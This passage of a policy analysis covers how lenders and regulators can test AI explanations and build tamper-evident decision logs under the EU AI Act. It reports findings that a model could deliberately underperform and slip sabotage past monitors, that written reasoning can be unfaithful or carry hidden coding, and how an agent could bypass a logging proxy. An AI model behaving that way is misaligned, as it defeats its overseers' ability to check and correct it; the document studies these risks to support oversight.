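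| Scaffolding | The model needs the extra steps that writing provides, but the words do not describe them | Alter or cut the text and see whether the answer suffers |
| Hidden coding | Particular word choices carry information that a reader would miss | Reword the text, keep its meaning and see whether performance drops |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a provider that reports a single "faithfulness score" tells a regulator little. Results also vary widely between models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an evaluation by Young in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 models with published weights. Training method predicted a model's score better than size did. The same paper cites evidence that rewarding a model only for correct answers lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without making it less accurate, so a provider that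 tests only for accuracy would miss the decline.

Models can also solve many problems without written reasoning. *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) tested frontier models on more than 30,000 questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and strategy, without letting them reason in writing. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person just over three minutes, and this task length has doubled roughly every year for six years. The study didn't test lending directly. But a credit officer with two hundred refusals to review in a morning has less than three minutes for each, so a model may well be able to settle a routine refusal without written reasoning, and any reasoning it does write could have no bearing on the decision.

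The newest evidence from developers supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over that reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected and could sometimes get sabotage past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign of hidden coding. It also stressed that the findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

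These results concern sabotage, so they don't show that Astra would misreport why it refused a loan. But they do make written reasoning less useful as evidence. It is most useful when it contains something damaging. An examiner has a strong lead, for example, if a model writes that it is refusing an applicant because of her sex. The examiner learns little from reasoning that mentions only her debts, and even less if the model rarely writes down anything damaging.

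According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its written reasoning than an earlier model, while Google DeepMind found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for the length of the text. None of the three companies publishes tests for all the problems in the table. The companies measure different things in different ways, mostly on private tests, so a lender can't use their figures to choose the most honest model.

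Model design may make explanations harder to check. Press reports suggested that Astra uses a "looped" architecture, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Such an architecture lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra than about rivals taking the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps.

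The AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft that US Senator Mark Warner released in June 2026, would need dependable records of what a consumer's agent did and why. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Rutgers law professor Goodman (2026) objects that reliable explanations of this kind do not exist yet, though she thinks a legal requirement could help push the technology forward. Until they exist, a law should require deployers to test a model's account of its own reasons against the system's behaviour before using it to meet their duty to explain.

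### Checks an examiner can run

An examiner from a supervisory authority or a court-appointed expert can test a stated reason without understanding the model's internals. The checks work on both scoring models and language models, but they all require the deployer to provide more than a description of the system.

| Check | What the deployer must supply | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Change the cited factor | The original file, the same model version and a way to submit altered files | That no unmentioned factor mattered more |
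| Rerun the decision | The stored inputs and settings, and everything the agent looked up | That the stated reason is right |
| Compare similar cases | A large set of decisions and letters, from which the examiner chooses | That the letters do not all share one false reason |

**Changing the cited factor.** If the lender said it refused an applicant because of debts of 20,000 euros, the examiner sets the debts to zero and submits the file again. If the score does not change, the reason is almost certainly false. If the score rises but the lender would still refuse her, debt may be one true reason among several, so the examiner needs to see the score as well as the outcome.

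This check can also wrongly suggest that a factor had no effect. If a credit file records the same missed payment in two fields, deleting one entry changes nothing because the model still has the other. Sudjianto and Burakov prove that two such duplicates can each seem to contribute nothing when tested alone. They also group a borrower's balance, credit limit and share of credit used, because changing only one produces an impossible record. An examiner should change linked entries together and keep the altered files realistic enough that a rigged model cannot recognize them.

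She should then change details the lender did not mention. Switching Alice's recorded sex would have quickly exposed Bob. Bordt and colleagues go further and say that an examiner who can submit test files should ignore the lender's explanations and look for bad decisions directly. That is good advice for a regulator investigating discrimination, but the applicant still has to act on her letter. If it is wrong, she may spend a year paying off debts that had nothing to do with the refusal.

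A language model may give different answers to the same file, so the examiner has to repeat the test. If the agent refuses the original file in 18 of 20 runs and the debt-free version in 17, debt was probably not the reason. If it refuses the debt-free version in only 3, debt clearly mattered.

One way to check an explanation is to rerun the decision on the same inputs. A scoring model that gave the applicant 4 points should give her 4 again. If it gives 6, the lender has changed the model, or has lost or altered part of the file. An agent built on a language model may give different answers even when nothing has changed. If it approves the same application in 6 of 20 reruns, the original refusal was partly due to chance, and a letter that mentions only debt leaves this out.

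Rerunning the software that produced an explanation gives only limited evidence that the explanation is true, because the lender may have tried several settings and disclosed only the ones that gave the explanation it liked. The examiner will get the same explanation and won't see the others. Hinns and colleagues compared a program that was free to change any factor with a version that avoided sensitive ones such as sex. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted version gave simpler explanations on average, so an examiner could not have spotted that version by the quality of its explanations. They recommend reproducible, standardised procedures over attempts to catch manipulation later. A lender should therefore have to fix any random settings before it sees the case.

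**Comparing similar cases.** Two applicants with nearly identical files should get similar reasons, and a factor that regularly changes scores should appear in some of the letters. Checking only a few cases can miss problems. In another experiment by Hinns and colleagues, the provider secretly avoided explanations that involved sex, relationship or marital status. An examiner with the provider's code and its stated rule for choosing explanations would have found nothing wrong in the first 10 cases, but eight of the first 100 broke the rule.

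Differences between letters may be legitimate, since heavy use of credit can mean one thing in a long, clean file and another in a short one with late payments. Consistency can be just as misleading, because a lender could blame debt in every letter, whatever the real reason. Agreement between several attribution methods isn't enough either, because developers can train a model so that the methods agree, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) shows.

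Paragraph 4 of the model clause entitles the authority to a full description of the system, which is not enough for any of these checks. A drafter should add a right to submit test files to the version that made the decision, for as long as the person can still contest that decision. Tests on written reasoning may also require the provider's help, because a lender that licenses a model may see only a summary of the model's reasoning. Providers resist sharing the full text, partly because rivals could train their own models on it. Davies and Bearman would give access only to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers, which would be enough for an examiner.

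### Requiring models people can read

A legislator could avoid much of this trouble by requiring interpretable models for some decisions. An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can follow directly, such as a points formula or a short list of rules. An inspector can read the reason for a refusal from the formula or rules instead of estimating it afterwards. Bordt and colleagues argue that forbidding black-box models is the only way to leave the company no discretion over its explanations.

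The usual reply is that simpler models make more mistakes. Krishna and colleagues note that complex models are often more accurate. If a complex model is right about one more applicant in every hundred, a lender with 100,000 applicants a year would make 1,000 more mistakes with the simpler one. The lender would wrongly refuse some people who would have repaid, and a letter truthfully explaining the refusal would do little to make up for the lost loan.

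The loss of accuracy depends on the task, however, and may be close to zero. Bordt and colleagues compared two diabetes models and found that a plain linear regression performed about as well as a more complex model. One small medical dataset proves nothing about lending, but it shows that a lender should have to demonstrate the loss of accuracy before citing it as an argument.

An interpretable model doesn't settle every argument about reasons either. The three-factor formula in the previous section was completely transparent, but the main reason for a decision still changed with the applicant chosen for comparison. Anyone with the formula, though, could see the lender making that choice. Bordt and colleagues expect explanations of interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this against a company with something to hide.

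For credit, hiring and public benefits, where the inputs mostly fit in a table and people often need to contest the result, the law should make interpretable models the default. A company could use a more complex model if it showed, on its own past cases, that the best interpretable model performed worse by at least a margin fixed in advance. The reasons given for the complex model's decisions would also have to pass the examiner's checks. Medical imaging needs a different rule because no short formula can interpret a scan.

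Under this rule, the lender could still use its agent's language model to collect the bank transactions and credit record, and a points formula could then make the decision. If the agent copied a stranger's debt into the file, the applicant could notice the error in her letter.

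## Writing the duty to keep logs

An examiner can rerun the refused applicant's case only if someone has kept what the agent worked from that night: the credit file as it stood then, the software version, the settings and the score. Credit files change and companies replace their models, so this material may no longer exist a few months later. Whoever drafts a logging duty has to decide which events a system must record, which details go into each entry, how long the log must be kept, who holds it and who may read it. The AI Act settles some of these points and leaves the rest to companies.

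### What the AI Act requires

Article 12, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, so the recording does not depend on a credit officer remembering to write something down.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* quotes the Act's three purposes for the log. The logged events must help identify situations where the system may present a risk or may have undergone a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and help the deployer monitor it in use. The purposes do not include helping an affected person contest a decision.

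Article 12 governs how providers build systems, and Articles 19 and 26(6) govern who keeps the logs. Article 19, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change the minimum.

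None of the three articles expressly requires the lender to keep recording switched on. But Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, so a provider can impose this duty by including it in the manual. A new statute should require the system to record.

All three articles are enacted, but like the other high-risk duties they do not bind the lender until 2 December 2027.

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the log must at least show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input data produced a match, and who verified the result. If police stop the wrong man at a railway station, a court can use these entries to find the image that matched him, the watchlist it matched and the officers who confirmed it. The log doesn't have to include images that produced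 no match, which protects passers-by but means that nobody can use the required entries to count the wanted people the system missed.

The Act has no such list for any other high-risk system. AAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Companies may therefore choose the wrong data. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished internal guide, presents the biometric items as the minimum for automatic logging in general. A lender that followed it would record the "reference database" for a loan application, which makes little sense, and could leave out the applicant's score.

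### Which events to record

Two draft technical standards are meant to show engineers how to implement Article 12. The European one, prEN 18229-1, covers logging under the AI Act and relies on an international one, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of the technical detail. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

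The European draft, published as CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. In the loan case, the agent never compared the address on the unpaid debt with the applicant's address. An ordinary log lists only what the software did, so it would not show this omission. The agent can record a missing check only if someone has specified beforehand that it should happen.

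The international draft, in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), groups the triggers for logging by where they come from.

| Trigger | Examples in the draft | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, outlier inputs, user requests and their outcomes | An application arrives and the agent refuses it |
| Automated monitoring | Attacks, unwanted bias, model drift | Refusals of women rise sharply in one week |
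| Human oversight | Manual interventions and audits | An officer reverses a refusal |

The provider works through these headings and uses its own risk assessment to decide which events the system logs. It must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. But if it never considered that the agent might confuse two people with the same name, it has little reason to log how the agent matches names to debts. According to the draft's introduction, developers often can't know what is worth logging until a system is running. The European draft has a section on continually reassessing what to log, but reassessment will help later applicants more than those whose cases exposed the problem.

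The European draft also sets a narrow standard for what a log should prove. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning for an authority or provider to verify that the system matched the version put on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The lending agent could pass both tests on the night it refused the applicant over a stranger's debt, because it was built to assess credit files.

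A statute should therefore list a small number of events that must always be logged and leave only additions to risk assessment. The list should include every action with an effect outside the system, every retrieval of information about a person, every human intervention and every change of version. It should also include blocked attempts. If the software stops an agent from opening a file it has no right to see, nobody is harmed, but the lender learns something important about the agent.

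Neither standard appears to be final. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the international draft had reached the final-draft stage by June, while the European one had only reached the enquiry stage, when national members comment. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) still listed both as under development in July. The catalogue entries give planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for the European standard and 14 June 2027 for the European adoption of the international one. If both are published on schedule, a lender will have about six months to adapt before its duties begin.

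The first published version may also contain known faults. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that lets AI standards skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. The committee would then address comments from the enquiry only in the next version.

### One refusal, field by field

Under the international draft, a log entry can contain a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data itself and an indication of severity. According to VDE, the draft requires error messages, the steps taken to handle each error, times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. Most of these details are for engineers repairing a fault. The refusal produced no error message, so an examiner would learn almost nothing about it from an entry with only those details.

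The entry below would be more useful. It uses the scoring formula from the loan example.

| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Case and number | Case 20931, entry 9 of 11 | Shows whether an entry is missing |
| Time | 14 December 2027, 02:13:07, UTC+1 | Puts events in order |
| Source | Lending agent, run 3 | Identifies the software that acted |
| Versions and settings | Agent 4.2, formula 7, language model build 118, random seed 5521 | Lets an examiner rerun the decision |
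| Event | Refused a loan of 15,000 euros | States the action |
| Data used | Income 40,000 euros (bank transactions, entry 3); one missed payment and debts of 20,000 euros (credit file, entry 4) | Supports the reasons in the letter |
| Checks | Name matched; address on one debt of 5,000 euros not compared | Exposes the stranger's debt |
| Result | Score 4, threshold 5 | Lets an examiner test the stated reasons |
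| People involved | None | Supports the role statement |
| Effects | Email to applicant (entry 10); file closed (entry 11) | Shows what the lender has to undo |
| Priority | High: refusal with an incomplete identity check | Brings the entry to someone's attention |

The log entry refers to the credit file in entry 4 instead of copying it, which works only if the lender keeps the file exactly as the agent received it. A link to the credit agency's live database would show an examiner the file as it stands on the day she looks, and the stranger's debt may have been removed by then.

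If the agent's language model wrote out its reasoning, the lender should also keep that text and label it as model output. The lender should not label it "reason for decision", because no one has checked that the text gives the actual reason.

The "people involved" field needs more than a name when someone takes part. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems share. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who does what, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercises. If an officer approves the refusal, an entry reading "approved by officer 14" doesn't show whether she saw the debts or only an approval button. The entry should record what was on her screen, what she could have changed and what she did, though even that would not prove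 that she thought about the case.

### Storing is cheap and reading is expensive

For a lender, the cost of storage is a weak argument against a full log. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each entry takes up 2 kilobytes. The log grows by 4 megabytes a day and reaches about 0.73 gigabytes after 183 days, small enough to fit on a phone. If the lender also stores the underlying files, with 250 applications a day and 500 kilobytes of bank transactions and credit records for each, those take up about 23 gigabytes over the same period. Video from a robot's cameras would take up far more.

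At ten seconds an entry, reading one day's log of 2,000 entries would take 5.6 hours. Reading six months of entries would take more than 1,000 hours.

An officer could read a random sample of 100 entries in 17 minutes. But if two of the day's 2,000 entries record a serious mistake, she has only about a one in ten chance of seeing either. A priority field works better for mistakes somebody anticipated. If it flags 30 refusals with incomplete identity checks, she can read them all in five minutes. A statute should require the deployer to set such flags, give a named person time to read the flagged entries, and keep some random sampling for problems nobody thought to flag.

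### How long to keep it

Under the six-month minimum, a lender that refused the applicant on 14 December 2027 could delete the entry on 14 June 2028. She may not learn about the stranger's debt until that September, when another lender refuses her, and by then nobody can establish what the first agent relied on.

The Act requires the lender to keep the log for an "appropriate" period, which may be longer than six months, but most companies will keep logs for only six months unless told otherwise. Banks may have to keep them longer anyway. Article 19 requires providers that are regulated financial institutions to keep these logs with the documentation they hold under financial services law, and Article 26(6) has a similar rule for deployers. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to keep records of consumer credit applications for 25 months.

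The draft European standard requires the provider to arrange for logs to be kept, where a hazardous situation can cause irreversible harm, until people can identify the harm and attribute it. This is sensible, but it leaves room for argument over which harms are irreversible. For example, a refused loan applicant can apply for another loan but can't get back the flat she lost in the meantime.

A fixed retention period is easier to follow and check. Two years for consequential actions and six months for everything else would cover most problems discovered late, without keeping routine entries as long. The deployer should also have to stop deletion as soon as someone contests a decision, because otherwise it could delay its answer until the log was deleted.

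### Who holds the log, and who may read it

Articles 19 and 26(6) cover only logs under the company's control. If the lending agent runs on the provider's servers, the provider may hold the log while the lender sees only a dashboard. If a hosting company stores the log, the provider and the lender may each claim that it is outside their control. A lender that changes provider can also lose access to its past logs.

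The deployer should hold a complete copy of the logs, or at least have a right to one that continues after the contract ends, because it has to answer the applicant's questions and can't do so from a dashboard. The provider needs less detail, since it can look for errors across many customers using versions, scores and error codes, without any applicant's name.

Holding the log also makes it possible to change it, so a legislator needs separate rules to protect it from alteration.

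Different readers need different parts of a log. The officer on duty needs the flagged entries, and an examiner needs the whole record of a contested case. VDE reports that the international draft lets third parties have logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. That is reasonable for a contractor, but it would be an odd condition for a refused applicant who wants to read the logs of her own case.

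The AI Act gives a loan applicant no access to the log, but Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to a copy of her personal data. That copy will include some of the log's contents, but probably not the software versions or the list of checks. A new law should let affected people obtain the log entries on their own cases, because those entries would be the best evidence if the lender's letter gave a false reason.

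### Recorders in robots, cars and machinery

An examiner can rerun lending software on the same loan file, but she can't restage a robot's accident in a hospital corridor, so robots need to record what they sensed as well as what they did. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal states. They argued that without one, investigators would struggle to find out how and why a robot caused an accident.

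*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), by Winfield, Jirotka and two colleagues, turns the idea into a draft open standard. The draft describes a device or software module that securely records what the robot sensed, how it moved and what its control system decided. If a resident fell beside a care robot, the recording could show whether the robot detected her, whether it decided to move and whether it touched her. The draft also covers near misses, which are more common than accidents and can reveal the same fault. The standard is voluntary, and this draft is a first version for discussion.

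Car makers already have a narrower logging duty under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems. Cars with these systems must carry a recorder that logs the event, date and time whenever the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or fails seriously. The list is short because the recorder's main purpose is to establish whether the driver or the system was in control. The log can't fully explain why the car braked, but the regulation fixes which events manufacturers must record, whereas two providers could choose different events under the draft AI standards.

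The EU Machinery Regulation, Regulation 2023/1230, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. For machinery with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, it requires data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems to be recorded and kept for one year. A separate log of interventions and new versions of safety software must be kept for five years after each upload. Both periods are longer than the AI Act's minimum. But the regulation reserves these records for proving compliance to a national authority, so it gives a worker injured by the machine no access to them.

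The Commission still has to add logging requirements to the machinery regulation under the Digital Omnibus, and these could fix the problem. They should at least let an injured person obtain the record through a court.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

A company can't log an agent that it doesn't know is running. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a US bill introduced in September 2026, addresses this problem. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026) explains that most organisations cannot reliably tell how many unauthorised agents are in their systems, who built them or what they can access. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for keeping a continuous inventory of agents, verifying who built and operates each one, monitoring them in real time and revoking their access.

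Axios's *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that the bill's standards should also cover how to "generate tamper-proof logs of the actions that agents take". Gottheimer's summary mentions monitoring but not logs. The two accounts are compatible, since the summary is a press release and needn't list every provision, but Axios's report is the only source for the logging provision.

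Even if Axios is right, the bill would create a weak logging duty. NIST would have a year after enactment to write the standards, which would be voluntary for most organisations. Federal agencies and contractors would face more pressure to follow them. Congress has not passed this bill or Senator Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, which includes a records clause alongside its rules on permission.

| Law or bill | Status | What it records | How long |
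|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Enacted; applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Events relevant to three purposes | At least six months |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Applies now to cars approved under it | Fixed list of driving events | Until newer entries fill the memory |
| Machinery Regulation | Enacted; due to apply from 20 January 2027 | Safety-related decisions; software changes | One year; five years |
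| Stop Rogue AI Act | Proposed | Agents' actions, according to Axios | Not reported |

### Privacy

A log that can prove how the lender treated an applicant also contains her income, her debts and when she applied. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than their purpose needs, so the lender can keep detailed logs but must justify each field. It can justify logging the income that entered the formula. If the agent used only her monthly income, the lender probably can't justify logging a full list of her purchases, unless an examiner would need the list to check how the agent calculated that income.

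Vague logging duties are bad for privacy. A lender that must log "relevant events" can defend storing almost anything as a precaution. A statutory list of fields makes it harder for the lender to claim that the law required it to keep more.

The same list helps with requests for deletion. Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their data erased in many situations, but not where a company needs the data to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims. If the applicant asks the lender a month after the refusal to erase everything about her, the lender can keep the entries that the logging law requires and must consider erasing the rest. Once the retention period ends, the lender can no longer rely on that law to keep the entries. If it stores names and credit files separately and puts only a case number in the log, it can delete personal data without leaving gaps in the log.

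One of the debts in the applicant's file belongs to a stranger, who has not agreed to let her read about it. She needs enough detail to recognise that the debt isn't hers, such as the creditor, the amount and the date. She doesn't need his address, even though the difference between their addresses exposes the mistake. The lender can tell her that the addresses don't match without disclosing his.

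Staff have reason to worry as well. A log of when an officer opened a file and when she approved the refusal may show that she took four seconds. This is useful evidence that her review was a formality, but a manager could use the same figures to rank officers by speed or dismiss the slowest. Officers who know they are being timed may also leave each file open for two minutes while they do something else, which would make the times useless as evidence. The law should let the deployer use these records to investigate a particular decision or test the review process, but forbid their use for routine performance ratings. Replacing names with codes and storing the key separately gives some protection against casual snooping, though colleagues in a team of three will still be able to work out whose entries they are reading.

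### Model wording

The clause below sets a minimum that standards can add to. Paragraph 1 makes recording a condition of acting, so if the logging software fails, refusals stop until someone repairs it. The paragraph makes an exception for systems that can't stop safely, such as a robot holding a patient, which must not let go just because its memory is full.

> **1. Recording.** A deployer may let an AI system take a consequential action only while the system automatically records its actions. If recording fails, the system must stop taking such actions, unless stopping would endanger someone.
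>
> **2. Events.** The system must record:
>
> (a) every action that has an effect outside the system, and every attempt at such an action that software or a person blocked;
>
> (b) every retrieval of information about a person;
>
> (c) every check that the provider's instructions require before a consequential action, including any the system skipped;
>
> (d) every approval, refusal, correction or other intervention by a person;
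>
> (e) every change to the system's version, settings or access, and every error or gap in recording.
>
> **3. Fields.** Each entry must state the time, the case, the software version and what happened. For a consequential action, it must also identify the information and settings used, the result, the effects, anyone who took part, and what that person saw and could change. The deployer must keep the information in the form in which the system received it.
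>
> **4. Retention.** The deployer must keep entries on a consequential action, and everything needed to rerun it, for two years. It must keep other entries for six months. If someone contests an action, the deployer must keep the related entries until the dispute ends. It must then delete any personal data that no other law requires it to keep.
>
> **5. Possession and access.** The provider must give the deployer a complete copy of the log, even after their contract ends. The deployer must give an affected person the entries on their case within 14 days of a request, without details that identify other people. The rules on confidential items in the duty to explain apply here too.
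>
> **6. Review.** The deployer must flag entries that suggest a serious mistake, and must give a named person enough time to read them and a random sample of the others. It may use entries about its staff to investigate an action or test its procedures, but not to rate their routine performance.

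## Making logs reliable as evidence

An examiner who receives the lender's log of the refusal has to find out whether it is complete, unaltered and true. The most damaging entry records that the agent never compared the address on one debt with the applicant's address. Before handing the log over, a manager could delete that entry or change "not compared" to "compared". Even if nobody altered the log, a bug could have made the software write "compared" on the night of the refusal. In each case, the log would look normal to the examiner.

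Article 12 of the AI Act does not specify how to protect a log from later changes. Engineers usually use a tamper-evident log, which lets other people detect such changes. This is a fairly good defence against a manager who edits the log afterwards, but it does not protect against a bug that records the wrong information in the first place.

### A hash chain in three entries

A hash function is a calculation that turns any data, from a single word to a whole credit file, into a short code of fixed length called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change almost certainly gives a different one. Anyone can check whether a file matches a hash, but they can't work out the file's contents from the hash alone.

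In a hash chain, the hash of each entry depends on the entry's own contents and on the hash of the entry before it. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, a design for controlling and recording AI agents, writes this as

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the content of entry i, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, the two bars mean "joined to", and H is the hash function.

Real hash functions are too long to work through by hand, but a toy version behaves similarly. Each entry below contains one number. Its hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the entry's number and dividing by 97. For the first entry, the previous hash counts as 0.

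| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Debts in the credit file | 20,000 | 7 × 0 + 20,000 = 20,000 | 18 |
| 2. Addresses compared | 0 | 7 × 18 + 0 = 126 | 29 |
| 3. Loan refused | 15,000 | 7 × 29 + 15,000 = 15,203 | 71 |

The manager now edits entry two so that the agent appears to have compared two addresses. When the examiner repeats the calculation, she gets 7 × 18 + 2 = 128, which leaves 31, but the log has 29. If the manager also changes the 29 to 31, entry three no longer matches, because its hash should now be 85 and the log has 71. Deleting entry two doesn't help him either, because entry three would then need a hash of 91.

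The toy function has only 97 possible results, so the manager could falsely claim that the agent compared 97 addresses, which also gives 29. SHA-256, a common real hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody is known to have found two inputs that give the same result.

### Leaving a fingerprint with an outsider

A hash chain that never leaves the lender reveals only careless tampering. A manager who controls the whole log can edit entry two and then recalculate every later hash, so that the chain reads 18, 31, 85 and is consistent. A computer can do this for millions of entries very quickly. The manager can also delete entries from the end, because no later hash depends on them.

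The company can remedy this by sending the latest hash to someone outside it. If the supervisory authority received the hash 71 on the night of the refusal, a log that ends in 85 cannot be the original. The authority doesn't need to see any applicant's data. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so sending one every minute adds up to only 46 kilobytes a day.

A trusted timestamp from a commercial service serves the same purpose. The lender sends the service a hash, and the service adds the time and signs the result. Racioppi's design would eventually use "qualified" timestamps, which come from providers approved under EU law and carry a legal presumption of integrity. The presumption helps to show that nobody changed the data after the stamp, but not that the data were correct when stamped.

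The manager can still change anything the lender has not yet stamped. If the lender gets a stamp every midnight, the manager has almost 22 hours to rewrite a refusal the agent issued at 02:13. Racioppi concedes this weakness and suggests shorter intervals or having a second party sign the entries too. A statute should set a maximum interval, and for actions that are hard to undo, it could require the company to send the hash to an outside party before the action takes effect.

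Hashes lodged outside the lender can also help an applicant who has obtained only the entries on her own case. She can't check an ordinary chain without the entries in between. A Merkle tree avoids this problem. The lender hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, and so on until only one is left, which it lodges outside. To check one entry out of 2,000, she needs that entry and 11 hashes, and she sees nobody else's data.

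Deletion needs planning, because removing personal data from a log entry changes the entry's hash and breaks the chain. If the entry contains only a hash of the credit file, the lender can delete the file when the retention period ends without breaking the chain. A short value, such as an income, is easier to guess from its hash, because anyone could hash every plausible income until one matched. The lender therefore has to combine the income with a secret random number before hashing it, and delete that number along with the income.

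### What an intact chain can miss

A hash chain preserves entries whether they are true or false, and it contains no trace of events that nobody recorded. Other tools fill some of these gaps.

Sequence numbers help reveal entries that are lost before they reach the chain. If the recorder numbers each action before the agent carries it out, and storage then fails briefly, the log will jump from 8 to 10. Without the numbers, the later entry would link to the earlier one and nothing would look wrong. But if the agent acts through a route the recorder doesn't monitor, the action gets no number, so the log shows no gap.

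Digital signatures help to establish who approved something. An officer signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, so the lender can't easily pass off a colleague's approval as the officer's. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a signature proves only that whoever held the key made it, not that the person understood or intended the particular action that followed. They argue that more cryptography cannot close this gap. If the officers' keys sit on a server that the agent can use, a signature may not even prove that a person was involved.

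The best way to check that a log is complete is to compare it with another company's records. The credit agency charges for the files it sends, so it keeps its own record of them. If it billed the lender for 251 files on a day when the log shows 250 retrievals, an entry is missing, and the lender can't fix that by editing its own log. This check doesn't cover the many important steps that happen inside the lender. No other company has a record of whether the agent compared two addresses, for example, so the examiner has to rerun the case to find out.

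After an accident with a robot, witness statements can be used to check the robot's log. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) proposed staging an accident in which an actor plays an 85-year-old woman who lives alone with a care robot. People playing a neighbour and a paramedic arrive without knowing what happened and write down what they saw. Investigators then receive their statements and the robot's data. In the scenario, the woman has bruises on her legs that fit a collision with the robot. If the log showed no contact, the investigators would have good reason to examine the robot's sensors before believing it.

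### Mandato

Racioppi tries to make the log complete by placing a program, called a proxy, on the agent's only route to its tools. In his design, a company signs a mandate that lists the tools an agent may use, the limits on each and how long the mandate is valid. The proxy checks every request against the mandate and decides, without using a language model, whether to let it through, block it or refer it to a person. It then adds the decision to a hash chain.

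The tools accept connections only from the proxy, so the agent cannot reach them without leaving an entry. This is much stronger evidence that the log is complete than a provider's promise that its agent logs everything. But it depends on how carefully the company sets up the arrangement. If someone at the lender also gives the agent a password for connecting directly to the email server, the agent can send refusals that never appear in the log.

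Racioppi has not reported any test results for Mandato, which was still being built when he published the paper. The most useful test in his plan would restart the proxy and interrupt its decision service while an agent is working, then compare the log with the requests that the tools received. Every request should have an entry, and Racioppi says he would treat any gap as a defect. He also plans to measure how long an outsider needs to check a million entries. He wants the delay Mandato adds to stay within 5% of a tool's typical running time for at least 95% of automatically approved requests. Until he has run these tests, regulators should treat Mandato as only a promising design.

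He calls the log tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. The Stop Rogue AI Act reportedly calls for "tamper-proof logs", which no software can guarantee. A drafter should ask for tamper-evident logs, because an examiner can test for that property.

### Joining logs from several companies

The loan applicant might have her own agent. She tells it to compare offers for a loan of 15,000 euros but not to apply. Her agent passes the job to a comparison site's agent and shortens her instruction to "find a loan of 15,000 euros". The site's agent then applies to the lender in her name. She never authorised the application, yet all three logs may be complete, unaltered and true, with a valid signature at every handover.

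Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for cases where the credentials are valid but nobody can trace the action back to a task that a person authorised. They consider such an action more dangerous than one with no credentials because it looks legitimate. They cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. That figure is for tracing within one organisation, which should be easier than tracing across several.

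To reconstruct what happened, an examiner has to know which entries in the three logs belong to the same job, so the companies need a shared case number. She also has to know how far their clocks differ. If the lender's clock runs ten seconds slow, its refusal may seem to come before the application. All three logs must also still exist. If the comparison site deletes its entries after six months, she can't tell where the instruction changed from the lender's log, even if it is kept for two years.

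One technical solution is to attach a record to the request and have every agent add a signed entry to it. The lender would then receive the applicant's original words along with the site's version. This works only if every company that handles the request takes part, and Surapani and colleagues doubt that anyone can always enforce that across different systems. Mandato doesn't solve the problem either, since its current model covers only agents that answer to a single authority.

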